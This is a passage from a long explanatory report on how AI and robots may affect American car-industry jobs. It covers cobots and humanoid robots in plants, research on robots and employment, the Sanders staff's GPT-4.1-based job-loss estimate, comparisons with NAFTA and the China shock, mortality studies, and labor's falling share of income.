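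Proposals to help such workers have to specify who qualifies. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending TAA to jobs lost to technology, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations. A list would prevent some disputes, but officials would still have to judge individual layoffs, because a company that cuts staff after buying software may also have lost customers. Hyman's research suggests that these judgments could be badly inconsistent. A worker's chance of help depended so much on which investigator handled the case that he could treat the assignment of investigators as a natural lottery.

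In a March 2026 paper, Equitable Growth proposed that most help be available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause of their job loss, with extra support where a particular shock does unusual harm. The group argued that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid person who loses a job to AI more generously than a low-paid person who loses one for another reason. It also called for fast aid and for funding that matches the scale of the disruption. The paper sets out principles, with detailed recommendations to follow. The second Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

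## What AI and robots are doing to jobs in car plants

By late 2026 no American car assembly plant ran without people. Carmakers were installing machines that could do more kinds of work than older robots. But the layoffs most often linked to these machines, at General Motors' Factory ZERO in Detroit, came mainly from weak sales of electric vehicles. Fain still has reason to worry, because a company that automates can shrink its workforce without laying anyone off, by hiring fewer people as older workers leave.

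### Why earlier robots did not empty the plants

GM's first robot, the Unimate of 1961, was a single arm that handled hot metal castings. It was enough of a curiosity to appear on the "Tonight Show", where, Haglund recounts, it knocked a golf ball into a cup, poured a beer and conducted the band. An arm that repeats stored movements can do all of this if somebody first puts the ball and the glass in exactly the right place.

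Robots that repeat fixed movements took over most welding and painting because a steel car body is rigid and stops at the same point every time. Final assembly is harder to automate because workers there fit wiring, carpets, seat belts and trim, often to several models on the same line. Soft parts bend and tangle, so these robots will miss them.

In the 1980s Roger Smith tried to automate far more than welding and painting. His robots painted each other at the Hamtramck plant, which is now Factory ZERO. GM got better results in those years from a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, which used fairly ordinary equipment and rehired many of the UAW members who had worked there before. Tesla later bought the Fremont plant, where Elon Musk repeated Smith's mistake. In 2018, after trouble building the Model 3, Musk wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that "humans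 are underrated".

A robot that does well in a demonstration can still be too unreliable for a car line, because the line moves so fast. At Ford's largest American plant, in Kentucky, a truck leaves the line every 45 seconds, according to *Gov. Beshear* (Kentucky Office of the Governor, 2026). A worker there who does one job on every truck does it 640 times in eight hours. A robot that got the job right 99% of the time would fail about six times a shift, and a line with 100 such robots would average one failure per truck.

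With AI, an engineer no longer has to program every position in a robot's movements. Instead, a trainer can steer the robot by remote control while its computer records the camera images and the motions. A model then learns from these recordings to produce suitable motions from new images. If this works well enough, the part no longer has to be in exactly the same place each time. But the method needs a great many recorded examples, and it doesn't by itself make a robot's hands more durable.

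### What the machines do

The oldest AI in car plants, in use for at least a decade, is inspection and maintenance software. A camera photographs a weld or a painted panel, and a model trained on good and bad examples flags likely defects. Other programs monitor a machine's vibration or temperature for signs that it will soon break down. This software can reduce the number of inspectors, but it also prevents stoppages, which leave everyone on the line idle.

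Unmanned forklifts and tuggers (small vehicles that pull carts of parts) replace workers more directly, because each does a driver's job. James Cotton, president of the UAW local at Factory ZERO, told the Miami Herald that the plant already uses both.

Cobots do work closer to that of assembly workers than older robots do. At Factory ZERO, the older robots mostly work behind walls, but the roughly 50 cobots move parts beside people and in some cases install components on vehicles. Cotton worries about safety as well as jobs, and says one of the cobots recently malfunctioned. At Stellantis, cobots deliver parts to the line and help with operations that take relatively long.

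Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, has gone furthest with this equipment. Brent Stubbs, the plant's chief administrative officer, says its final assembly shop has more than 300 robots and 500 people, while a typical shop might have 30 robots. Robot dogs, called Spot, inspect the welding line for defects. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Can man and (dog) robot work together?* that new hires are often nervous around the dogs, so a state-funded training programme gives them time to get used to one.

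*Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything* (Hansen, 2026) reports that some workers in the assembly shop supervise machines from a tablet, while others still work seat belts into position by hand and make sure that buttons snap into place. Earlier robots could not do these soft, fiddly jobs, and people still do them despite ten times the usual number of robots.

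### Growth in Georgia, fewer jobs in Louisville

Hyundai's plant is adding jobs. It had more than 3,800 workers at the end of 2025, and the company has promised Georgia 8,100 jobs by 2031 in return for incentives worth an estimated $2.1 billion. In June 2026 the plant began building a third model, the Kia Sportage hybrid, and its manager expects to reach full capacity of 580,000 vehicles in 2028, according to *At the Hyundai Metaplant, manufacturing grows to three models* (Van Brimmer, 2026).

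This shows that a heavily automated plant can employ thousands of people, but not that automation created the jobs, because Georgia had no such plant before and any new factory would have had to hire. The jobs also do little for Fain's members, since the plant is non-union. Rinberg lists the shift of production to the non-union South as a separate cause of the UAW's troubles, along with foreign competition and what he calls a chaotic transition to electric vehicles.

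Ford's Louisville Assembly Plant is a better test, because it is an existing UAW plant that the company is converting. Ford is spending $2 billion to build the Fathom, an electric truck due in 2027, according to *Inside Ford’s $2B overhaul of its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant* (Compton, 2026). Ford expects Louisville to be its most automated plant in the world. Three smaller lines will each build a section of the truck, with robots and AI features that spare workers the most awkward movements.

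When Ford announced the conversion in August 2025, it planned for about 2,200 hourly workers, some 600 (about a fifth) fewer than the plant then had. Robots account for only part of that cut. Ford also designed the truck to have 20% fewer parts than a typical vehicle, which leaves less assembly work for workers or robots to do, and the plant to have 40% fewer workstations.

Lear, which makes car seats, is opening a 440,000-square-foot "dark" factory, one so automated that it hardly needs lights, north of Detroit. It will supply GM's assembly plant in Orion Township. If Lear employs few workers there, GM's employment figures won't reflect the labour saved, so counts that cover only the Detroit Three will miss some of the effect of automation.

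Stellantis's partnership with Microsoft is harder to judge, because its projects are only planned so far and the number of projects is a poor guide to how many jobs they will affect.

Sam Fiorani of AutoForecast Solutions says electric-vehicle plants tend to be the most automated. Companies have spent a century fine-tuning the lines that build petrol cars, he says, so new technology is harder to fit into them. If he is right, the industry's retreat from electric vehicles may slow automation. The retreat has also eased fears of job losses in engine and transmission plants. The UAW once estimated that electric vehicles threatened more than 30,000 jobs there, but in April 2026 GM said it would spend $830 million to expand such plants.

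### Humanoid robots

Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In September 2026 the group put a training centre for Atlas into full operation at the Georgia site, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The group plans to use about 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years, and to build an American factory that can make 30,000 a year.

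Atlas was still in training that autumn, with people steering it by remote control. It is due to start regular work in Georgia in 2028, according to *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its first job will be sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the cars on the line will need them. Hyundai hopes to move it on to assembling parts by 2030.

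Sequencing is a sensible place to start because someone can correct a mistake before the part reaches the line. People also do this job now. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms briefly and carry 30 for longer, and it changes its own battery after about four hours. In November The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that the robot was going to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world tests there.

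Hyundai's managers deny that the robots threaten jobs. Vice chairman Chang Jae-hoon has argued that people will still have to operate, train and maintain them. They will, but each robot probably won't need its own person. If one technician looked after ten robots and each robot did the work of one person, nine of every ten jobs would be gone. Fewer jobs would be lost if the plant expanded or if the robots did only part of each job.

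Tesla has made bigger promises for its own humanoid robot, Optimus, and has not kept them. In January 2025 Musk said that the company planned to build roughly 10,000 that year and that he was confident several thousand would be doing useful things by year-end. A year later he said that Optimus was not in use in Tesla's factories "in a material way" and that the robots there were mostly learning, according to Electrek (2026).

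By September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week. But their hands broke, suppliers could not keep up, and the AI coped badly with tasks or settings it had not practised, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

On 21 October Tesla announced that it had started producing its Optimus robot in Fremont, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It gave no output target, as EconoTimes reported in *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The line is designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk expected to need at least another year to reach that rate, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The robot has roughly 10,000 parts, and the hands were still the hardest to get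 right.

Musk now expects to deliver robots to other companies in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla also lacks data to train them on. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise in what he calls an "Optimus Academy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Many of the first robots may therefore spend their time practising instead of replacing workers.

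Chris Walti, who led the Optimus project until 2022, doubts that the human shape belongs in a factory. According to Futurism's *Shots Fired*, he said that most industrial work is highly repetitive and depends on speed, and that the human form is "not a useful form factor" for it. The counterargument is that car plants already have aisles, racks and tools made for people, so a humanoid could take over a job without a rebuild. That could matter a good deal in older UAW plants, where rebuilding is expensive. But car workers can take little comfort from Walti's objection, which implies only that a differently shaped machine would replace them.

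### Which layoffs automation caused

GM laid off 1,300 workers at Factory ZERO in late March 2026, amid slow sales of the electric vehicles built there. It called the layoffs temporary. In June, Gibson (2026) described GM in the television segment *Tech Report* as "replacing more than 1,000 workers with automation" at a Detroit plant. That is very unlikely, because each of the 50 cobots would have had to do the work of 26 people.

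The plant's workers make a narrower complaint. Cotton wanted GM to recall some of his members instead of bringing in cobots. Andrew Bergman, a laid-off worker, blamed the job losses on GM's decision to build "extravagant luxury EVs" and said the company was using the layoffs to install cobots that "can take away future work". His claim about future work can't be tested until sales recover. If GM then builds as many vehicles as before and recalls fewer people, the cobots will be part of the reason.

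It is harder to tell whether automation caused other Michigan layoffs. In early December 2026, official notices listed more than 1,200 coming layoffs in the state's car industry, according to CBS News' *More than 1,200 automotive layoffs listed in upcoming Michigan WARN Act notices*. The federal WARN Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closures, but not to state whether a machine is taking over the work.

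Nexteer, a parts maker in Saginaw, is one company where automation seems to threaten jobs. In June as many as 300 to 400 workers there stood to lose their jobs over the next few years through automation and consolidation, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Opposition mounts to 4th UAW-backed contract at Nexteer* (2026). The outlet was campaigning against the contract that the UAW had negotiated. In November Nexteer laid off workers, soon after another supplier, Dakkota, announced that it would close two plants, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Michigan autoworkers face wave of layoffs as UAW bureaucracy enforces corporate restructuring* (2026). Even the June estimate doesn't separate automation from consolidation, which can eliminate jobs without any new robots.

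### Employment figures and the research on robots

Nationally, recessions and sales have affected car industry employment much more than robots have. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.3 million jobs making vehicles and parts in 2000. The total fell to around 620,000 in mid-2009, during the recession in which GM and Chrysler went bankrupt, then recovered to roughly a million by the mid-2020s. Carmakers kept installing robots throughout the recovery.

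The United States built about 12.8 million vehicles in 2000 and 10.6 million in 2024, according to the carmakers' international association. That is roughly ten vehicles per worker in both years. This measure is crude, because vehicles have become larger and more complicated, which takes more labour, and the share of imported parts has changed. But if robots had replaced workers on a large scale, output per worker should have risen far more.

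Robots did still eliminate jobs. The best-known estimate comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compared American local economies between 1990 and 2007 by how much their industries had adopted robots. The paper predicted adoption from what the same industries were doing in Europe, to avoid counting places where local troubles had led companies to automate. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot.

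At that rate, 50 robots would eliminate about 165 jobs, an eighth of the number laid off at Factory ZERO. This is a rough guide, since Acemoglu and Restrepo studied older industrial robots, which are generally faster and stronger than cobots. The rate is also an average over the whole economy, so many of the lost jobs would be in shops and other businesses that depend on factory wages.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, came closer to testing the carmakers' claim that a plant must automate to keep its work. They followed about 55,000 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The firms that bought robots later employed more people, but their competitors lost jobs, and the overall association between robots and employment was negative. Carmakers and Fain can therefore both be right, because robots can protect workers at the company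 that buys them while reducing jobs across the industry.

German evidence shows how those losses can happen without layoffs. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots reduced factory employment between 1994 and 2014 but did not make workers already in the factories more likely to lose their jobs. Many of them changed occupation within the same company. The whole loss came from companies hiring fewer young people, and job growth in business services offset it in total employment. German unions and works councils have more say over layoffs than American unions do, so robots might lead to more layoffs in the United States.

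A union that watches only for layoffs would miss this kind of decline. It could lose no current members to layoffs and still be much smaller in twenty years. Louisville may become an American example if Ford reaches its lower number of workers through buyouts and transfers.

In their research on pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the change in America's wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries, as the Senate HELP Committee staff noted in their 2025 report. This finding supports Fain's complaint about wages better than his forecast of vanishing jobs, because automation can lower workers' relative pay without eliminating their jobs, by making their skills less scarce.

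### AI and office jobs

Most research on AI itself concerns office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from America's largest payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. This resembles the German pattern, in which companies stop hiring before they lay off workers. However, higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may also have hurt young programmers.

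Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied. The two results can both be true, because comparing people who already have jobs misses people who were never hired. Both studies also use data from before the AI systems of 2026, which can do far more of an office worker's job without help.

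Carmakers employ many office workers. In June 2025, Ford chief executive Jim Farley said he expected AI to replace "literally half" of all white-collar workers in the United States, and the Senate staff quoted him in support of their own forecast. His prediction carries some weight because he decides how many office workers Ford employs, but he was talking about the whole country, not announcing a plan for Ford.

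Office cuts, like factory layoffs, can be wrongly blamed on AI. In August 2024 GM laid off more than 1,000 salaried employees in its software and services division after a review by new managers. Software is among the work most exposed to AI, but GM said it made the cuts to simplify the organisation. The first large effect of AI on carmakers' payrolls could still come in offices, where Fain's union has few members.

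### Sanders's ten-year forecast

Sanders has said that without safeguards, "in 10 years the idea of a manufacturing job will no longer exist." The United States has about 12.6 million manufacturing jobs, so it would have to lose more than 1.2 million a year for his forecast to come true. In the worst stretch on record, from 2000 to early 2011, it lost about half a million a year.

It would also take more than six million robots nationwide, if each one worked two shifts and replaced two people. Tesla's Fremont line could build that many in just over six years at its full design capacity. But in September the company was building several hundred a week, or perhaps 15,000 to 35,000 a year, and it does not expect to supply other companies until late 2027. Factories would then have to install the robots and get them to work reliably at line speed.

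AI has improved fast enough that big job losses are possible by 2036, particularly in moving and sequencing parts. Better models could quite suddenly enable robots to generalise, and once one robot has learned a task, the company can copy the software to all the others. Robots' hands, batteries and supply chains improve more slowly. The assembly line workforce could plausibly become much smaller within ten years, but on present evidence it is not reasonable to forecast that manufacturing jobs will disappear altogether.

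Sanders's staff did not predict it either. They estimated that AI and automation would replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years, including 924,408 (61%) of the jobs held by "team assemblers", a category that includes many car workers. About 590,000 assemblers would still have jobs.

### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff began with a federal database that breaks American occupations down into tasks, with detailed lists for 774 occupations and 15,638 tasks in all. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to classify each task by whether technology could automate it within ten years fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. They then combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones. They converted each score into a percentage of jobs lost and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

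Suppose an occupation has four core tasks and two supplementary ones, and that full automation scores 1, partial automation 0.5 and no automation 0. The model rates two core tasks as fully automatable, one as partly and one as not at all, which gives 2.5 points, or 5 after doubling. It rates one supplementary task as fully automatable and the other as not, which adds 1. The occupation scores 6 out of a possible 10. If 1.5 million people work in it, this method counts 900,000 jobs as lost. (The scores here are invented to show the method.)

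GPT-4.1 judged the tasks from short written descriptions, and nobody tested whether a machine could do them. A sentence about fastening a part to a frame doesn't cover doing it 640 times a shift or how a wiring harness bends. The weights also don't reflect how long each task takes, so a core task that might take a worker six hours a day counts the same as one that takes ten minutes.

The staff also didn't consider whether automation would save money. A robot may be able to do a job and still cost more than the person who does it now, especially in a small workshop that makes many different things in short runs. The model's estimated loss was 40% for both registered nurses and home health aides, whose work depends heavily on physical care and patients' trust. Hospitals and families seem unlikely to hand over so much of that work within ten years, even if machines could do it.

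The staff were fairly open about the weakness of their method, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and calling their result "one potential future". Sanders's office left out those cautions when it announced the findings in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, though it did mention that the numbers came from a "ChatGPT-based model". It gave the total as "up to 97 million jobs", which sounds like an upper limit, but the staff had calculated only a single figure.

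## Where AI resembles NAFTA as an economic shock and where it differs

A company can cut its American payroll by moving work to Mexico or by automating it, and either way workers lose their jobs. Fain's comparison rests on that similarity. AI and NAFTA differ in who decides, how quickly and where jobs are lost, and what a town has left afterwards.

| | NAFTA | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress, then each company that moves | Each company that adopts it |
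| Speed | Tariffs fell over 10 to 15 years | Software can spread in months, robots take years |
| Places | Factory areas, above all in the South | Office cities, and car towns if robots improve |
| Work affected | Whole industries, such as clothing | Tasks within many occupations |
| Who gains first | Companies with plants in Mexico, exporters, shoppers | AI companies and the businesses that use their products |
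| Can government reverse it? | It can leave the treaty, but plants rarely return | It has no treaty to leave, but can tax or restrict uses |

### Who decides, and how fast

Members of Congress had to vote on NAFTA, so its opponents knew when the decision would be made and whom to blame for it. There will be no such vote on AI, which firms can adopt without asking the public. The share of large firms using it rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr that Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026) summarises.

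The contrast is smaller than it looks, because NAFTA did not itself move factories. It made moving them cheaper and less risky, and each company then decided whether to go. Congress also affects the cost of automating, for instance through how it taxes wages and machinery, though few voters would see a tax bill as a vote on AI.

Any of the three governments could have left NAFTA on six months' notice, and the USMCA eventually replaced it, but a new treaty doesn't reopen a plant that closed in 1998. A government could tax robots or ban particular uses of AI, though foreign carmakers would keep their robots unless their own governments did the same. An automated plant at least stays in the town, so the company can hire people there again if the machines work poorly, as GM's did in the 1980s.

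NAFTA's effects were slow. American tariffs on Mexican goods averaged only about 2% in 1993 and reached zero by the early 2000s, and employment in the exposed areas declined gradually. Office AI could move much faster, since replacing someone who works on a laptop might take little more than installing a program. EIG, whose own view is more hopeful, raises this possibility but responds that replacing millions of people would need data centres that take years to build. Robots also need factories, parts and installation.

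National figures show little job displacement from AI yet. Since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to SIEPR, a research institute at Stanford. A post on the New York Fed's blog, *Liberty Street Economics*, reports that layoffs have remained uncommon and that firms have adjusted to AI mainly by retraining employees. So any comparison is between a measured effect of NAFTA and what is still mostly a forecast about AI.

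### Economists who compare AI with the China shock

Economists usually compare AI with the China shock rather than NAFTA because they have studied the China shock more. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University expects the "Rust Belt" of that period to be followed by a "wired belt" of cities full of office workers. His index puts 9.3 million American jobs and about $200 billion in annual income at risk, and he names San Jose, Seattle and Boston among 14 areas that stand to lose most. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him predicting that these workers will be more forceful activists than factory workers were, because they "know their congressman's phone number".

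EIG considered much the same risk and was reassured. It compared the workers most exposed to AI with the roughly 6 million workers, about 5% of the workforce, who had been most exposed to Chinese imports. Around 60% of that earlier group had no more than a high-school education, its chief economist, Adam Ozimek, said in a podcast (EIG, 2026). Most of the workers exposed to AI have degrees, and they earn more.

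In the China shock, low-paid workers in the industries hit hardest lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over 16 years compared with similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. Many of the better-paid workers had left before the mass layoffs.

EIG also expects AI's effects to be spread more evenly. The ten areas most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average. Chakravorti's cities look worse partly because he compares them with manufacturing areas rather than with the average place. EIG is right that concentration matters, because a hundred people who lose their jobs in a small town may be competing for ten vacancies, when in a big city they would have thousands to apply for.

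Its argument about pay is weaker. Well-paid workers could escape the China shock because 82% of Americans worked in industries it didn't affect. If AI can do half the tasks in a quarter of all jobs, an accountant who wants to change occupations will have fewer safe ones to choose from.

More important for Fain, EIG's measure of exposure is based on whether AI software could halve the time a task takes, so it picks up work done on a screen and mostly misses car assembly. An assembler who loses a job to a robot would be much more like the victims of the China shock, who had less schooling and lived in factory towns. The reassurance therefore applies to the UAW's members at universities but not to those in car plants.

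David Autor shares EIG's view of geography. In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, he told Gardels that America has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but nobody speaks of a "clerical shock" because "there is no clerical capital of America". He does think AI resembles the China trade shock in one way, since both are big changes that can happen quickly.

Another of Autor's contrasts between AI and Chinese competition applies less well to NAFTA. He says that Chinese competition was a disaster for most American firms, except very big multinationals, whereas firms will welcome AI because it lets them produce the same with less. The Detroit carmakers belong to that exception, and GM campaigned for NAFTA. A furniture maker ruined by imports might join its workers in lobbying for tariffs, but a carmaker that saves money by replacing its workers has no reason to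 side with them. In this respect, Fain's comparison of AI to NAFTA is closer than the economists' comparison to Chinese competition.

Torsten Slok of Apollo accepts the comparison with China and finds it encouraging. He argues that cheap Chinese parts made American factories more productive, and that the factories' real value added rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024. He also points to radiology, where AI now does part of the work but the number of radiologists has still grown by about 10% in a decade, according to *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

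Slok's figure for factories measures output, and factories produced that extra output with millions fewer workers, which is what Fain fears. Radiology is a better example, but it depends on doctors ordering more scans when scans become cheaper. A household with two cars probably won't buy a third because the price has dropped by $1,000.

### One plant that moves and one that automates

The two shocks can affect a town differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. The town has 20,000 adults and a car-parts plant with 1,000 workers, each paid $60,000 a year. Local suppliers employ another 500 people. Every five jobs at the plant or its suppliers support one job in the town's shops and services, and the plant pays $4 million a year in property tax.

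If the company moves production to Mexico, its suppliers lose their main customer and cut 300 jobs. If the plant instead stays and makes the same output with 600 people, it buys as many parts as before.

| | Plant moves to Mexico | Plant stays and automates |
|---|---|---|
| Plant jobs lost | 1,000 | 400 |
| Supplier jobs lost | 300 | 0 |
| Shop and service jobs lost | 260 | 80 |
| Total jobs lost | 1,560 | 480 |
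| Yearly plant payroll lost | $60 million | $24 million |
| Yearly property tax from the site | falls to $1 million | stays at $4 million |

The table assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another in the town. That assumption is harsh but close to what happened after the China shock. Autor et al. (2021) found that factory job losses caused by trade reduced the share of local people in work almost one for one. *Places versus People* (2026) reports that other jobs also did not make up for the losses in several other rich countries, including Germany, France and Australia. Workers in the affected American areas even became less likely to move away, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*.

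Automation does less than a third of the damage in this example, and the schools keep their funding. But the company may automate again. If it cuts the workforce by 40% twice more, 216 people remain, and the town has lost nearly four-fifths of the plant's jobs even though the plant never closed. Workers replaced by robots would also have had less help, because they could not apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which before 2022 was open to workers whose plant moved to Mexico.

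Bargaining power differs even more. Moving the plant leaves the union with no members there and gives the company an example to cite at its other sites. After automation, the 600 remaining workers can still stop all output, and the union pays strike benefits to 600 people instead of 1,000. Each striker therefore has more power than before, but only while the plant can't run without them. Managers could hardly replace 600 strikers, but they might keep the plant running during a strike if its workforce had shrunk to 216.

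A union could also bargain for a share of the savings. If the robots cost $10 million a year, the company saves $14 million a year. Winning half of that could raise pay by about $11,700 for each of the 600 remaining workers, though the 400 who left would get none of it.

### Deaths in the places that NAFTA hit

Job counts don't measure what happens to people afterwards. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Amy Finkelstein, Matthew Notowidigdo and Steven Shi studied deaths. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. They scored each zone's vulnerability to Mexican competition in nearly the same way as the earlier study of jobs and votes.

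The three economists then used records of every death from 1986 to 2008. They adjusted for age so that a zone wouldn't look unhealthy just because it had many pensioners. They also compared zones in the same region with similar amounts of manufacturing. Death rates in more and less vulnerable zones moved together until NAFTA took effect in 1994, then rose steadily in the more vulnerable zones relative to the others.

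From 1994 to 2008, yearly death rates in the quarter of zones most vulnerable to NAFTA averaged 1.9% higher than if those zones had been only as exposed as the least vulnerable quarter. In a zone with average exposure, the increase was 0.68%, or roughly six more deaths a year per 100,000 people, on top of about 880. The result held after allowing for Chinese imports and the opioid epidemic.

Death rates rose most among men who were 25 to 44 when NAFTA began. Their rate rose by 8.9% in the most vulnerable quarter relative to the least vulnerable, compared with 0.9% for men of 65 and over. The younger men had also lost more jobs. But people over 65 accounted for about half of the additional deaths, because far more people die at that age. Three-quarters of these additional deaths over 65 were among women, mostly widows. The economists suspect that children and grandchildren who had lost their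 jobs could no longer help them with money.

Deaths rose from nearly all the main causes, not just from drugs, alcohol and suicide. People in vulnerable areas also smoked more and reported worse health. *The Silk Road of Ashes* (Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, 2026) independently reached a similar result. It found that death rates at ages 25 to 55 rose by 2.1% in highly exposed areas.

These deaths could outweigh the small gain that economists usually credit to NAFTA. Finkelstein and her colleagues started with an estimate that the agreement raised real wages by 0.11%, then subtracted the value of the lost years of life, counting each year as worth two to five times a year's spending. For a 45-year-old man, the result was a net loss equal to 0.17% to 0.45% of his yearly spending. They offer this as an illustration, not an assessment of the whole agreement.

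IELP Blog's *NAFTA and Mortality* objects that the study covers only competition from Mexican imports, leaving out exports, lower prices and any effects on health in Mexico. It suggests looking at Canada, where the same competition may have done less harm if social policy was better. The objection to the study's scope is fair when applied to the paper's title or to any claim about NAFTA's total effect, but it does not explain away the rise in deaths in the places that faced the imports.

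### What the deaths imply for AI

Recessions tend to reduce death rates. The study separated factory jobs from all others to find out why trade was different. In the recession that began in 2007, a fall of one percentage point in the share of adults with factory jobs raised local death rates by 1.4%, while an equal fall in other employment lowered them by 1.1%. On this account, trade raises death rates because more than 80% of the jobs it eliminates are in factories, compared with 15% of those lost in that recession.

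In the invented town, 400 jobs equal 2% of the adult population. At these rates, annual deaths would be 2.8% higher if the plant automated those jobs, and 2.2% lower if AI replaced 400 office jobs instead.

The fall in deaths is hard to believe. Recessions end, and most of the deaths they prevent are among old people who were not working, perhaps because the air is cleaner when business is slow. Layoffs caused by AI might be permanent and would do little to clean the air. The "other" jobs in the study also include jobs in construction, shops and restaurants, which may be a poor guide to the effects on accountants.

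Nobody yet knows why losing factory jobs does so much harm. The study found that deaths also rose when people other than working-age men lost factory jobs, and fell when working-age men lost other kinds of jobs. This is evidence against the idea that the harm comes from putting working-age men out of work. The remaining suggestion is that factory jobs offer better pay, longer tenure and more union representation, so the next job is much worse. If that is right, a well-paid programmer who ends up working in a warehouse could be in the same danger as a laid-off machinist.

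The evidence for the warning about factories is stronger, but it too comes from trade shocks and recessions. No one has measured whether deaths rise as much when a plant cuts workers but maintains its output. A town that keeps its tax revenue and suppliers may cope better.

### Whether workers will share the gains

Fain's deeper complaint is about who gets the money. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers' share is below half.

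In a separate official series that covers only nonfarm businesses, the labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

Labor's share of income falls when productivity grows faster than real pay. In the first quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.9% higher than a year before, while real hourly pay was only 1.4% higher, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Fain was right when he told his members in June that wages had not kept up with productivity.

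A smaller share can still be more money, since 50% of $120 is more than 55% of $100. Economist Alex Tabarrok makes a related objection in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026), questioning whether a falling share means that anyone has transferred income from workers to owners. But workers' gains have been slim. Real hourly wages have risen by 3% since the end of 2019 and profits by 50%, according to figures that Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economist, quotes in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

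In theory, AI should reduce the workers' share of income further. Suppose companies spend $50 on machines for every $50 on wages, and the price of machines halves. If companies then use twice as many machines per worker, the split stays the same. If they use three times as many, because the machines can now do nearly everything the workers did, they spend $75 on machines for every $50 on wages, and the workers' share drops from 50% to 40%. The share also falls at the invented plant. If it adds $100 million in value a year, automation cuts wages from 60% to 36% of that value. Moving the plant to Mexico would remove both its wages and its profits from American income.

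Most of the decline in labor's share of national income came too early for AI to have caused it. Barr said in a November speech, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), that the decline began in 2001. He listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Some of the decline is only a change in how income is classified. Bernstein cites research attributing about a third of the fall in the corporate sector to owners who began taking their pay as profit for tax reasons.

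The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the fall in labor's share of income since the pandemic resembled the aftermath of earlier recessions. The decline happened within industries rather than through a shift of business towards industries that pay out less in wages. That pattern is consistent with automation, but equally consistent with weaker unions.

Tariffs make the workers' share of income look lower in the most recent figures. If businesses pay $55 to workers and $45 to owners, the workers' share is 55%. If the government then collects $3 in tariffs through higher prices, the official method divides $55 by $103 and gets 53.4%, although the owners are no better off. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) removes such taxes and finds no decline between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026. So tariffs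 of the kind Fain supports account for part of the decline that seems to support his argument about AI. Prakken's data stop before the second quarter of 2026, when the official share fell by almost another percentage point.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and restraint in hiring (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). Scheid (2026) disagrees and credits AI with at least some of the higher productivity.

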